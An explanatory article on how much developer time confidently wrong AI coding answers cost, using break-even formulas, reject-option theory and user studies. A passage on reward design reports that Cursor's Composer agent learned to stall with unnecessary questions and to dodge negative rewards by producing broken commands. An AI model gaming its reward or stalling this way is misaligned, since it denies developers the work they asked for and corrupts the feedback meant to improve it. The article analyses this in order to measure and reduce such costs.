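# The debugging cost of confidently wrong AI answers in software work, and how it is measured

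## What is a confidently wrong answer, and what does it cost a developer?

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models to write, change and explain software. A confidently wrong answer is a plausible but incorrect output that the assistant presents as correct. "Confidently" describes how the answer comes across to the developer, not a probability inside the model. The assistant can instead decline, or abstain, by returning no answer or code change, or by reporting that it could not do the task.

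*9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), a catalogue from Columbia University's DAPLab, includes an error made by an assistant writing code to change the status of a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The database holds two identifiers for the ticket, Jira's own and an internal one, and the assistant calls the right update function but passes it the wrong identifier. The rest of this example is invented, but ordinary. The developer reads the line, sees a sensible function and an ID, and accepts it. Nine days later a colleague asks why finished tickets still show as open, and someone spends an afternoon tracing the problem to that line. If the assistant had replied that it could not tell which identifier Jira expected, the developer would have looked it up in a minute.

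When an assistant declines to answer, the developer has waited for the reply and still has the whole job to do. But the developer already had that job before opening the assistant, so it is fair to compare a wrong answer with doing the job after a short wait, not with getting a correct answer.

### The parts of the cost

Checking time is the time a developer spends reading, running and testing AI output to find out whether it is right. Developers check correct answers too, so it is hard to decide how much of this time to attribute to errors. One can count only the minutes spent checking wrong output, or count all checking time, since nobody would check an assistant that never erred.

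A false lead wastes time in a different way. If the assistant attributes a bug to the wrong file, the developer may search there for an hour or write new code based on the mistaken diagnosis. Little of this work is recorded, because the developer often deletes the results before anyone else sees them.

Repair time comes next, and covers finding, undoing or fixing an error that AI output introduced. It depends on how far the error gets before someone catches it. Developers exchange changes to code as patches, and a patch submitted to a project for review is called a pull request. Merging a patch means accepting it into the project's main code, and reverting it means undoing it after the merge. Discarding a bad patch before the merge may take seconds, but reverting it later can be slow if other people's work has come to rely on it. An error that passes the first check and surfaces later, or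 never, is a missed error. If nobody finds it, it affects users but adds nothing to developers' recorded hours.

Confidently wrong answers also take time from people who never asked the assistant anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon called a "deep dive" meeting after a series of outages, at least one of which, according to several publications, involved AI-assisted changes. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, blamed the company's own AI agents for a jump in outages in its retail organisation. It also reported that senior engineers must now sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. This takes senior engineers' time even when a change has nothing wrong with it, and a count of hours spent on outages would not include that time. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a related shift, with developers releasing more software while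 working longer hours and fixing problems after the code goes live.

The relative size of these parts determines the break-even accuracy, the chance of being right above which an answer saves time compared with declining.

### Why an immediate crash is the cheaper error

A program that crashes immediately usually stops near the faulty line and prints where it stopped, while the developer who just made the change still remembers it. A wrong value doesn't stop the program, so other code reads it, stores it and calculates with it. The symptom appears somewhere else, perhaps weeks later and after dozens of unrelated changes.

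AI-written code may be prone to failing silently. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting such code, lists the typical forms: code that catches an error signal and discards it, functions that return an optimistic value when they should have stopped, and tests that cover only the easy path. It describes the pattern as something engineers begin to notice after working with these tools for a long time, which is weaker evidence than a count of such failures.

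Older evidence on bugs in general mostly points the same way. In a survey reported in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), 72.8% of respondents found silent bugs more problematic than traditional ones. *SoK* (2026), a study of bugs in operating-system kernels, measured the time from the first observed failure to the patch. The median was 111 days for hangs and 57 for corrupted state, where the symptom appears far from the cause, compared with 26 for null-pointer errors, which leave a clear sign near the cause. These are calendar days, so they include waiting as well as work. According to the University of Edinburgh teaching notes *Feedback on Reviews of Eisenstadt Paper*, many of the hardest bugs in a 1997 collection of programmers' worst bugs had a large gap between cause and effect.

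Hirsch and Hofer (2021), in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, asked programmers about their most recent bug instead of their worst one. Across 102 answers, locating the bug took 4.4 hours on average and fixing it took 2.1. Bugs that showed up as incorrect behaviour were no slower to locate than crashes. The median was 0.7 hours for incorrect behaviour and 1.0 for crashes, and the means were 2.2 and 10.2, partly because the crashes included several memory errors, which are notoriously slow to track down. These figures deserve only moderate weight, because the respondents estimated their own times and most were former fellow students of the researchers. The times also leave out the period before anyone knew there was a bug, and in a quarter of cases it was a customer who discovered it. The results suggest that the extra harm from a quiet error probably comes mostly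 from the time before anyone notices it and from whatever people build on it in the meantime.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu developed with an AI coding agent. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person looking at the system's output caught about 70% of them. In one case, a function searched for a file in three wrong places and fell back to a cruder mode for five days. The automated tests missed the error because their sample files were in the same wrong layout. Wu selected only silent failures, all from one system, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

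Repair can still be difficult when a developer hands it to another AI system. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair machine-learning code with deliberately planted bugs, and found that the difficulty of a repair depended most on how observable the bug was.

### How the check moved away from the keyboard

GitHub Copilot, which completed lines and functions inside the editor, appeared as a preview in June 2021, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a person had to explicitly accept every suggestion in that period. Chat assistants followed from late 2022 and returned whole blocks of code in response to plain-language requests. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files and run commands over many steps, became common in 2024 and 2025.

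*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into six levels by what a person still approves. The paper is about security, but its levels also show where someone could catch an ordinary mistake.

| How the developer uses the tool | What a person approves | How far a flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Every suggestion, before it enters the file | The line |
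| Chat | Whether to copy each fragment | The fragment |
| Edits across several files | Each set of changes | The repository |
| Agent that runs commands under supervision | Single commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, build server and connected services |
| Agent that works unattended | The finished result, such as a pull request | Shared infrastructure and production |
| Agent that starts tasks itself | The policies that govern it, and exceptions | Anything the policies allow |

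The levels describe a way of working rather than a product, so the same agent can run supervised at one time and unattended at another. With line completion, the developer who would otherwise have typed the line checks it in seconds. With an unattended agent, the check comes at the end, covers much more code, and may fall to a colleague who never saw the original request. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents over six months. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that lets low-risk changes written by bots be merged without human review, so the first person to encounter an error in one may be the engineer on call.

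Agents also run the tests, read the error messages and try again, which removes many crashes before a developer sees the code. As a result, a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that produce no error message, though these works did not measure that.

### Six kinds of evidence

In a lab study, researchers give developers a set task and watch them do it. They can plant a wrong answer and time the developers' whole response to it, but they learn little about how often such answers occur in ordinary work or how much extra work one causes a month later.

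A randomized trial uses chance, rather than preference, to decide which people or tasks are assigned to work with AI. It measures total time but not how much of that time was spent on wrong answers, and the total depends on which tasks enter the trial. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed developers in its second trial, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

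Surveys reach far more people and can cover things that logs don't record, such as an afternoon spent following a false lead, but they rely on memory and impression. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, quotes a result from METR's first trial, in which developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%.

Session logs record the exchange between user and assistant, including when the user objects or discards the code. An error the user never noticed looks the same in the log as a success.

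Telemetry, the automatic records from editors, code repositories and delivery systems, can cover a whole company for months. It can show reverts and churn, which is the share of new code that developers rewrite or delete soon after writing it. It rarely shows why developers changed the code. They may have been fixing an AI error or following a change of plan.

A benchmark sets AI systems fixed tasks and grades the results automatically. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with tests to grade each patch. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) distinguishes the submit rate, the share of runs in which an agent hands in a patch, from the resolve rate, which counts only patches that pass the tests. Mehta calls an agent's tendency to change code that needs no change "action bias." Benchmarks show which patches fail, but because no developer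 takes part, they don't measure how much time a developer would lose to those failures.

### The net effect is not the cost of the errors

Most studies of AI in software work report how much faster or slower people were, or how much more they produced, with the tool than without it. This net effect includes the cost of wrong answers, but that cost can't be worked out from the net effect alone.

The total time an assistant saves doesn't show how much time its wrong answers waste. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, or 600 minutes in total. The assistant gets seven right, and each of those takes 20 minutes, including the check. It gets three wrong, and each of those takes 90 minutes, because the developer follows the bad answer for half an hour before doing the task by hand. The total is 410 minutes, which a trial measuring total time would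 count as a success because it saves 190 minutes. If the assistant had instead declined those three tasks after two minutes each, and the developer had then done them by hand, the total would have been 326 minutes, so the wrong answers added 84 minutes. If another assistant got all ten tasks right but helped only a little, so that each took 41 minutes, the total would also be 410 minutes, with no time lost to wrong answers.

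The same caution applies to widely cited figures. Michels and colleagues compare three: field experiments in which developers finished 26% more tasks a week, a randomized trial that found a 19% slowdown, and team telemetry in which code-review time rose by 441%. They argue that the three are compatible given their differences in method, scope and time horizon. They may well be right, but none of these figures measures the cost of wrong answers. Review time, for example, rises when there is more code to review, even if the code is no worse.

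Studies don't measure even the net effect in a common way. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and found 187 different markers, their term for anything a study uses to represent productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Time was the most common category, and researchers recorded task time in seconds, minutes, hours and percentage changes, on agreement scales and in interviews. They conclude that even closely related results can usually be compared only by direction, so readers can tell whether work got faster but can't compare how much faster across studies.

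They then classified the direction of each result in the 27 studies that examined productivity explicitly. Of 167 results, 63.5% were positive. The positive share was 71% for developers' perceptions and 54.5% for objective measures, and negative results were about twice as common among the objective measures (14% against 7%). Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees that AI improved their productivity could mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, and many scales do not distinguish between the two. The count is rough because it gives small and large effects the same weight and lets a single paper contribute several results.

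Developers' judgments of the tool itself ran against the trend, with five of eight results negative, mostly complaints about accuracy. Eight results are few, but negative judgments alongside otherwise positive results are what one would expect if people save time overall and still lose some of it to wrong answers. Wittig and colleagues ask researchers to consider the downstream effort that imperfect suggestions cause, as well as speed and output. The literature has no settled way to account for this effort. Some studies report the accuracy of AI output as a result, while others treat it as a background condition that might distort the result.

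## When is a wrong answer worse than no answer?

How often an assistant must be right to be worth using depends on how long the task takes by hand and how much trouble an error causes. A short calculation can combine the two.

### The break-even accuracy

Let B be the minutes a developer needs to do the task alone, v the checking time, and p the chance that the answer is right. If the answer is right, the developer spends v minutes checking it and is done. If it is wrong and the developer notices, the check has still taken v minutes. The developer then spends r minutes undoing whatever the answer led to and does the task by hand after all, which takes another B. On average, answering costs

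v + (1 − p)(B + r)

and declining costs B. Answering is therefore cheaper when

p > (v + r) / (B + r)

and the right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, as long as the developer catches every error. The wait for a reply doesn't appear because the developer waits in both cases, though it does count against using the assistant at all.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand (B = 60), checking the answer takes 10 minutes and undoing a bad one takes 20. The break-even accuracy is 30/80, or 37.5%, so an assistant could be wrong on most tasks of this kind and still save time. Shorter tasks require higher accuracy. If the task takes 15 minutes by hand and the other two figures stay the same, the break-even accuracy rises to 86%.

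Developers also miss errors. Let d be the chance of catching one, and R the full later cost of a missed one, including tracing it, repairing it and redoing the work. Answering then costs

v + (1 − p)[d(B + r) + (1 − d)R]

With d = 0.8 and R = 240, a wrong answer takes the developer 112 minutes on average beyond the check, up from 80, and the break-even accuracy rises to about 55%. More than 40% of those 112 minutes come from the one error in five that they miss.

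All of these inputs are invented, and R is the hardest to estimate. A missed error in a throwaway script may lose no time, while one that takes down a service can lose a working week or more. If R is 40 hours, the break-even accuracy is 91%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, avoids estimating R by calculating how large it can be before a tool loses more time than it saves. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It is worth using only if a missed error loses less than 600 minutes, and readers can judge whether theirs do. To calculate this threshold from a study, researchers would have to inspect the finished work for errors both with and without the tool.

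*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) puts real times into a version of the simpler formula, although for professional work in general. It tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took 404 minutes per task on average, by their own estimates, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the model must succeed about 27% of the time to break even. GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, and by this calculation experts using it work at 0.87 times their unaided speed. With GPT-5, at 39%, they work 1.12 times as fast. Asking for more attempts helps only above the break-even rate. With unlimited retries, the speed rises to 1.39 times for GPT-5 but drops to 0.46 times for GPT-4o. The formula has no term for undoing damage or for missed errors, and Patwardhan and colleagues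 acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### A less accurate assistant can save more time

Accuracy usually varies a lot between tasks. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a developer's tasks and 30% of the time on the hard half, and every other input is the same as in the second example. One version of the assistant always answers, while another declines the hard half.

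| | Easy task | Hard task | Average task | Share of all tasks it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 15.6 min | 88.4 min | 52.0 min | 62.5% |
| Declines hard tasks | 15.6 min | 60.0 min | 37.8 min | 47.5% |

The version that declines the hard tasks gets fewer than half of all tasks right but saves an average of 22.2 minutes per task compared with working alone. The more accurate version, which answers them, saves 8 minutes. Answering the hard tasks therefore reduces the average saving by 14.2 minutes per task.

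Most of that gap comes from missed errors. If the developer caught every mistake, the two versions would take 40 and 37 minutes of the developer's time, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

Whether declining saves time also depends on how accurately the assistant identifies hard tasks. If it declined half its tasks at random, each task would take 56 minutes on average, longer than if it always answered. Refusing an easy task wastes 44.4 minutes here, while answering a hard one wastes 28.4. If the assistant misjudges easy and hard tasks equally often, declining the ones it judges hard still saves time as long as it misjudges fewer than about 39% of all tasks.

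In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) made the same point formally, for a person who either accepts an AI recommendation or ignores it and does the task alone. They assume that people ignore recommendations the AI is unsure of, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. Giving up some of that accuracy can be worthwhile if the AI then performs better where people do rely on it.

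Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for the team's payoff instead of accuracy. The expected payoff, which gives partial credit for the confidence a classifier assigns to the correct label, mostly rose. But when they scored the decisions themselves, the payoff fell in all eight comparisons on real data, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths. A less accurate assistant can be the better one, but this training method did not reliably produce one.

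### Chow's rule and the price of an error

The break-even formula is a special case of a rule from pattern recognition, where a program assigns each input to a category and may reject the ones it is unsure about. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the program rejects an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting.

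*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to the ratio (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting, w_c the cost of being correct and w_e the cost of an error. This ratio is the highest chance of error at which answering still makes sense. In the coding example, w_r is B, w_c is v, and w_e for a caught error is v + B + r, so the ratio is (B − v) / (B + r), or 50/80. The program should answer as long as its chance of being wrong is below 62.5%. Its chance of being right is then above 37.5%, the same threshold as before.

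The rule needs the true probability that each answer is right, which no real system has. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. For a coding assistant, that might mean one threshold for writing tests and another for changing a database. An assistant that estimates a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 45% will answer where it should decline, and in the example with missed errors the developer loses about 12 minutes each time.

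Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, apply the idea to language models by giving each query a running cost, a price per second of delay, a price for an error and a price for an abstention. The price of an error or an abstention is what the user would pay to avoid it. At a wage of $60 an hour, an error in the example above costs $112 and an abstention costs $50, because abstaining gives up the 50 minutes that a correct answer would have saved. At these prices, the model should answer unless its chance of being wrong is above 45%.

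Their experiments tested six models on questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and varied the cost of errors and delay but not the cost of abstention. When delay cost nothing, slower and more expensive reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20 (the abstract gives $0.01). Five minutes of repeated work costs $0.20 at a wage of $2.40 an hour. This is good evidence that the cost of running a model matters little next to the cost of its errors, at least when a person has to redo the work, but the experiments don't show how often a model should decline to answer.

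Zellinger and Thomson also criticise a measure of AI costs that treats repeated attempts at one question as independent. A model that fails a question once often fails it again for the same reason. The retry figures in *GDPval* are based on the same assumption, so they probably overstate how well retrying works.

### When to show a code suggestion

Researchers and companies have used this kind of threshold most directly in line completion. Unrequested suggestions interrupt developers, so an editor can save them time by showing nothing.

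Conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF) is one procedure for deciding whether to show a programmer a suggestion. It scores a suggestion higher the likelier the programmer is to accept it, and lower the longer it takes to arrive. Each time the programmer stops typing, a series of small models predicts whether a suggestion is worth generating and whether the programmer would accept it. If acceptance looks unlikely enough, the editor shows nothing. The cut-off can be set so that programmers would have rejected at least 99% of the hidden suggestions.

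The researchers tested CDHF on recorded sessions from 535 programmers and found that it could have hidden a substantial share of the suggestions they rejected. Because the test used old sessions, it couldn't measure how much time programmers would have saved or how they would have behaved with fewer suggestions.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained a similar threshold into Tab, its completion model. In its example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then the chance of acceptance minus 0.25, so the model learns to show a suggestion only when that chance is at least 25%. According to a summary by Plushcap (2025), the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That would mean the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79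 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which suggests that developers would have rejected most of the suggestions the new model no longer showed.

But acceptance is only a proxy for correctness. The model gets the same reward whether a developer accepts a confidently wrong line or a correct one, so the missed errors that make up most of the cost in the earlier example count as successes. The work on CDHF also found that rewarding acceptance can lead to worse suggestions. GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. Its post *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters developers keep, which should expose errors that developers soon delete but not those they never find.

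Rewards can also make declining too attractive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. A summary by daily.dev reports that the agent learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, and to avoid negative rewards by producing broken commands. A reward that counts declining as zero omits B, the term in the cost model for what the developer loses when the agent declines, which is an hour in the example.

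### Checking time is a choice

So far v and d have been separate inputs, but a developer who checks for longer catches more errors. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance that the error is still undetected shrinks exponentially with time. If 10 minutes of checking catches 80% of errors, as in the example, the developer spends the least time overall by checking answers to hard tasks for about 18 minutes and answers to easy ones for less than two. This lowers the break-even accuracy only slightly, from 55% to 52%. A hard task still takes 80 minutes with an AI answer, compared with 60 by hand.

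A developer who follows this policy misses an error in about 3.9% of both the easy and the hard tasks, because the extra checking on the hard tasks cancels out the extra mistakes. In Lijo's model, a better assistant makes the work faster but doesn't lower the rate of missed errors until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

The policy only works if the developer knows how reliable each answer is. A developer who trusts the assistant as much on hard tasks as on easy ones would spend less than two minutes checking each answer. The hard tasks would then seem to take 14 minutes each, but the total would be about 145 minutes each once the missed errors were discovered. Confidently wrong answers make this mistake more likely because they look like correct ones.

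Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked short financial summaries for wrong figures. When the reviewer was told that 3% of the drafts contained an error, although the real rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the summaries went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the real rate, it let no wrong figures through. The results fit the smooth curve less well, because in a related test nearly every review checked either everything or nothing. The experiment used a single AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it supports the logic of the argument more than any claim about how developers behave.

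The developer who decides how hard to check an answer may not be the one who has to deal with a missed error. If that falls to a colleague or the engineer on call, a developer who counts only their own time will treat R as zero. With v and d back at 10 minutes and 80%, that developer's break-even accuracy is 22%, while the team's is still 55%. On the hard tasks, where the assistant is right 30% of the time, using the answer saves the developer about five minutes but loses the team 28.

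*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result, and the employer sees only the outcome. In the model, a small difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker does the task by hand or delegates it, with or without a check. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because some workers respond by delegating more and checking less. This can happen even if no worker is careless or mistaken about the AI. The result is theoretical, and how common the problem is depends on who deals with errors in a particular team.

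### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that a developer who catches an error starts over. A wrong patch often contains a usable test, or is right except for one condition. If half the work is usable, redoing the task takes 30 minutes instead of 60, and the break-even accuracy falls from 55% to 43%. If the developer also caught every error, the task would take no longer with an answer than without one, even if the assistant was always wrong.

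This assumption can greatly change a result. Lijo recalculated the GPT-5 figure from *GDPval* for the full range of possibilities, and the speedup ranged from 1.12 if a failed draft must be completely redone to 3.56 if it takes no time to fix. The true speedup is probably above the minimum. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, the most common rating was acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Small errors may matter more in code than in a report or a slide deck, since an almost correct program can still fail.

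Wrong answers may also take longer to check than right ones, because the developer tries to work out why something looks odd. If checking takes 10 minutes for a right answer and 25 for a wrong one, the effect is the same as adding 15 minutes to r. This raises the break-even accuracy from 37.5% to 47% in the first example, where the developer catches every wrong answer.

A developer who reads through an unfamiliar module to verify a patch learns about the module, and may do the next task there faster. Patwardhan and colleagues note that reviews get quicker as an expert gets used to a task, and that a second request can correct what went wrong with the first. But writing the code by hand also teaches the developer about the module, possibly more, so it isn't clear that this learning is a reason for the AI to answer rather than decline.

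B leaves out errors in the developer's own work. Suppose 5% of tasks done by hand end in a missed error that adds the same 240 minutes. When the assistant declines to answer, the task then takes an average of 72 minutes instead of 60, and redoing a task after a bad answer also takes longer. The break-even accuracy drops from 55% to 49%, and it would drop further if the developer missed more errors.

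The model fits coding agents least well, because they can work while the developer does something else. An agent that runs for 40 minutes and fails uses only the developer time needed to write the request, return to the task and check the result. Failed attempts therefore take less of the developer's time, and it becomes reasonable to try an agent on tasks it will probably get wrong. But a developer with a deadline who gets a wrong patch after 40 minutes is still 40 minutes behind, whereas if the agent had declined after two minutes, the developer could have started work almost at once. A developer who runs several agents also has to check all their patches, so checking time limits how much gets done.

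El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a cost model for this way of working, with the developer as an occasional supervisor. It adds up the costs of running the AI, human oversight and correction, and infrastructure, with an allowance for output that people reject and agents redo. Nobody has yet fitted the model to real projects, so its constants have no values. El-Ramly cites Anthropic's figure of about $13 per developer per active day for typical use of its coding agent, Claude Code, equal to the cost of 13 minutes of work at $60 an hour. Under heavy automated use, the bill can approach or exceed the cost of the developers' labour, and then even a failed attempt that nobody has to review is expensive.

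## What happens when a developer is given code that looks right and is wrong?

The coding examples above used invented figures for the checking time, the chance of catching an error and the repair time. Researchers can measure these by watching people work. Two of the most detailed studies date from 2022 and 2023, so their percentages describe older tools, but their observations of how checking goes wrong are less dated.

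### Checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022

For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 people from one large organisation as they solved short programming tasks with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. The tasks took about 12 minutes on average. Straight after the task, each participant watched the recording and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, because a log can show that a programmer paused for eight seconds after a suggestion appeared, but not whether they were reading it.

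Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, compared with 14% for writing new code. All Copilot-related activities, including waiting for suggestions, writing prompts, postponing checks and editing accepted code, took up 51.5%.

Neither share measures the time lost to wrong suggestions. When participants stopped to verify a suggestion, they accepted it 70% to 80% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and they rejected most of the others without stopping to verify them. So most checks were of code they went on to use. The study also had no condition without AI, so it can't show how much of the 51.5% replaced other work, such as looking things up. Of the 21 participants, 17 thought Copilot had helped them finish faster. METR later labelled screen recordings of work with and without AI, so time use in the two conditions can be compared.

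Programmers sometimes accepted Copilot's code planning to check it later, which Mozannar and colleagues call "deferring thought". One reason was that Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey text, and accepting one turned on the usual colours that make code easier to read. Another was that the code wasn't finished. In one case, Copilot suggested a line that called a function it had not written yet, so the programmer couldn't judge the line until a later suggestion supplied the function.

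When programmers accepted a suggestion and deferred verifying it, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds checking it before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds in total once later checks were included. A tool that timed only the pause before acceptance would miss almost four-fifths of the checking time. Programmers also edited 53% of these deferred suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. The deferred suggestions may have been worse, or programmers may have accepted lines they already meant to change. The study's labels don't distinguish between the two. The study also could not capture errors that surfaced after the session, which lasted about 20 minutes at most.

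### Missing an error and running out of time

A developer who can't tell whether code is right may accept a wrong answer or run out of time while checking. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) counted these outcomes separately in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. In live programming, the editor shows the values each line produces and updates them with every edit, so the developer doesn't have to add print statements and rerun the code.

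The 17 participants, all but two of whom were students, worked in an editor with an AI assistant. Eight had live values and nine had an ordinary Run button. For each of two tasks, everyone received the same five AI suggestions and had 10 minutes. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, settling ties alphabetically, and none of its five suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table with missing values, and two of its five suggestions were correct.

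Ferdowsi and colleagues then compared what participants believed about their code with whether it was right. They found six failures, all in the group without live values. On the letter-pair task, three people submitted wrong code that they thought was correct. On the table task, three ran out of time before working out which suggestions to trust. One person failed in both ways.

Of the three who accepted wrong code, one never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion and didn't notice that two letter pairs had tied. One of them had chosen that suggestion partly for its opening comment, which falsely described the code as resolving ties alphabetically. A reader who trusts that description has no reason to test how the code handles ties.

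The people who ran out of time had a different problem. One added a print statement to each suggestion, ran them all, and lost track of which had looked promising. Two of the suggestions were correct, so part of this time went on failing to recognise a right answer rather than on dealing with errors.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206 for both), so the study is better evidence that these two kinds of failure exist than that live values prevent them. Still, five of the eight people with live values found the tie by looking at intermediate values, compared with only one person in the other group. Live values make any line easier to check, while a warning about uncertain code would show the developer which line to check first.

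Someone who misses an error stops work early, so if a study measures only completion time, the missed error looks like time saved. This affected the timing results on the letter-pair task. The median participant with live values took 3 minutes and 51 seconds longer than the median participant without them, but when Ferdowsi and colleagues excluded participants who had submitted wrong code, the group with live values was 10 seconds faster. Neither difference was statistically significant.

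### What has changed since those studies

About 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026, according to a count cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), professional developers describe moving from writing code to supervising it. The 22.4% figure from 2022 can't be assumed to hold for this kind of work. Deferred checking has probably become more important, though, because a developer who lets an agent finish before looking at anything defers checking the entire patch.

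Models have improved greatly, but they still make mistakes often enough for checking to matter. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines AI responses from the development of a codebase written entirely by AI. Claude and Codex independently scored the same kinds of statement. Claude scored 23.0% of responses as having at least one inaccurate part, and Codex scored 21.6% that way. Human reviewers agreed with at least 93% of the AI verdicts in every category they checked. Statements of checkable fact were wrong less than 6% of the time by Claude's count, but root-cause diagnoses were wrong about 10% of the time. A wrong diagnosis is the kind of mistake most likely to make a developer look for the problem in the wrong place. The figures come from a single project, and an inaccurate part of a response doesn't always affect the code.

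### False leads when the check is perfect

In most studies, researchers judge a fix by running tests, but a wrong fix can pass them. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, used a proof tool instead. Participants repaired programs in Eiffel, a language in which each routine can carry a contract, a formal statement of what the routine requires and what it guarantees. The tool tries to prove that the code meets its contract for every permitted input. It doesn't check whether the contract specifies the right behavior, but if the contract does, a successful proof leaves little doubt that the fix is correct.

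The researchers randomly divided 29 volunteers into two groups and gave them up to two hours to work on nine buggy programs. One group could use GPT-4o mini, and the other had no AI. Neither could use a search engine. Four people in the AI group didn't turn up, which left 10 people with AI and 15 without.

The group without AI solved more tasks and got fewer wrong. AI seemed to save some time on the easier tasks that people solved, but nobody with AI solved the hardest. Novice programmers did better with AI, while experienced ones did better without it. Huang and colleagues drew no statistical conclusions from such small groups. The comparison also used a small, older model and an uncommon language, so it provides little evidence about whether current models help with debugging. It also measures only the net effect of AI.

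The recordings are more informative about the time lost to wrong answers. On tasks they failed to solve, some participants with AI spent a long time pursuing a useless direction. Huang and colleagues call the pattern a "hallucination loop". The model offers a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, the programmer tries the fix, the proof fails, and the programmer adjusts the fix and tries again. Participants sent an average of 3.6 prompts on unsolved tasks and 2.8 on solved ones, so they probably lost much of the time trying out answers rather than asking for more.

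These loops happened even though participants could find out at once that a fix had failed. In the cost model, the chance of catching an error was close to 100%. But a failed proof shows only that this fix doesn't work, not that the diagnosis behind it is mistaken, and a programmer who still believes the diagnosis will keep repairing the fix. The time spent recovering from a wrong answer (r in the formula) can therefore be long even when the check is fast and catches every error.

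A developer can also miss a correct answer among wrong ones. On the hardest task, the model gave one participant a list of supposed problems, some of them irrelevant, along with several fixes. The participant tried the fixes one at a time, became frustrated and gave up before reaching the one that worked. Blind copying doesn't explain most of these failures, since half of the AI users never pasted in any of the model's code, and only one pasted fix ended up in a final version.

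These cases can't give a figure for minutes lost per wrong answer, because people without AI also spent time on tasks they couldn't solve, and some of the AI group would have failed the hardest tasks anyway. Having another suggestion to try may also have kept people working on a task they would otherwise have abandoned for an easier one.

### Why code that one did not write is hard to debug

*Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) explains why a developer might stay in such a loop. Starr and Storey interviewed 27 professional developers, most with more than a decade of experience, about what they think and feel while looking for the cause of unexpected behaviour. Troubleshooting starts with confusion, when a developer realises that their mental model of the program no longer explains what it does. The developer then changes things and watches what happens, using intuition to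 decide where to look, until they have a model that fits. They can fix the problem only after that, and if the fix fails, they go back to rebuilding the model.

Developers who wrote the code already have most of a mental model of it, while those debugging someone else's code have to build one and also work out what the author was trying to do. Starr and Storey cite an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which 12 professionals diagnosed 27 real bugs. They found four of the bugs very difficult because nobody had documented certain flags, functions or data structures. Starr and Storey take this as a sign that the professionals were struggling to infer what earlier developers had intended.

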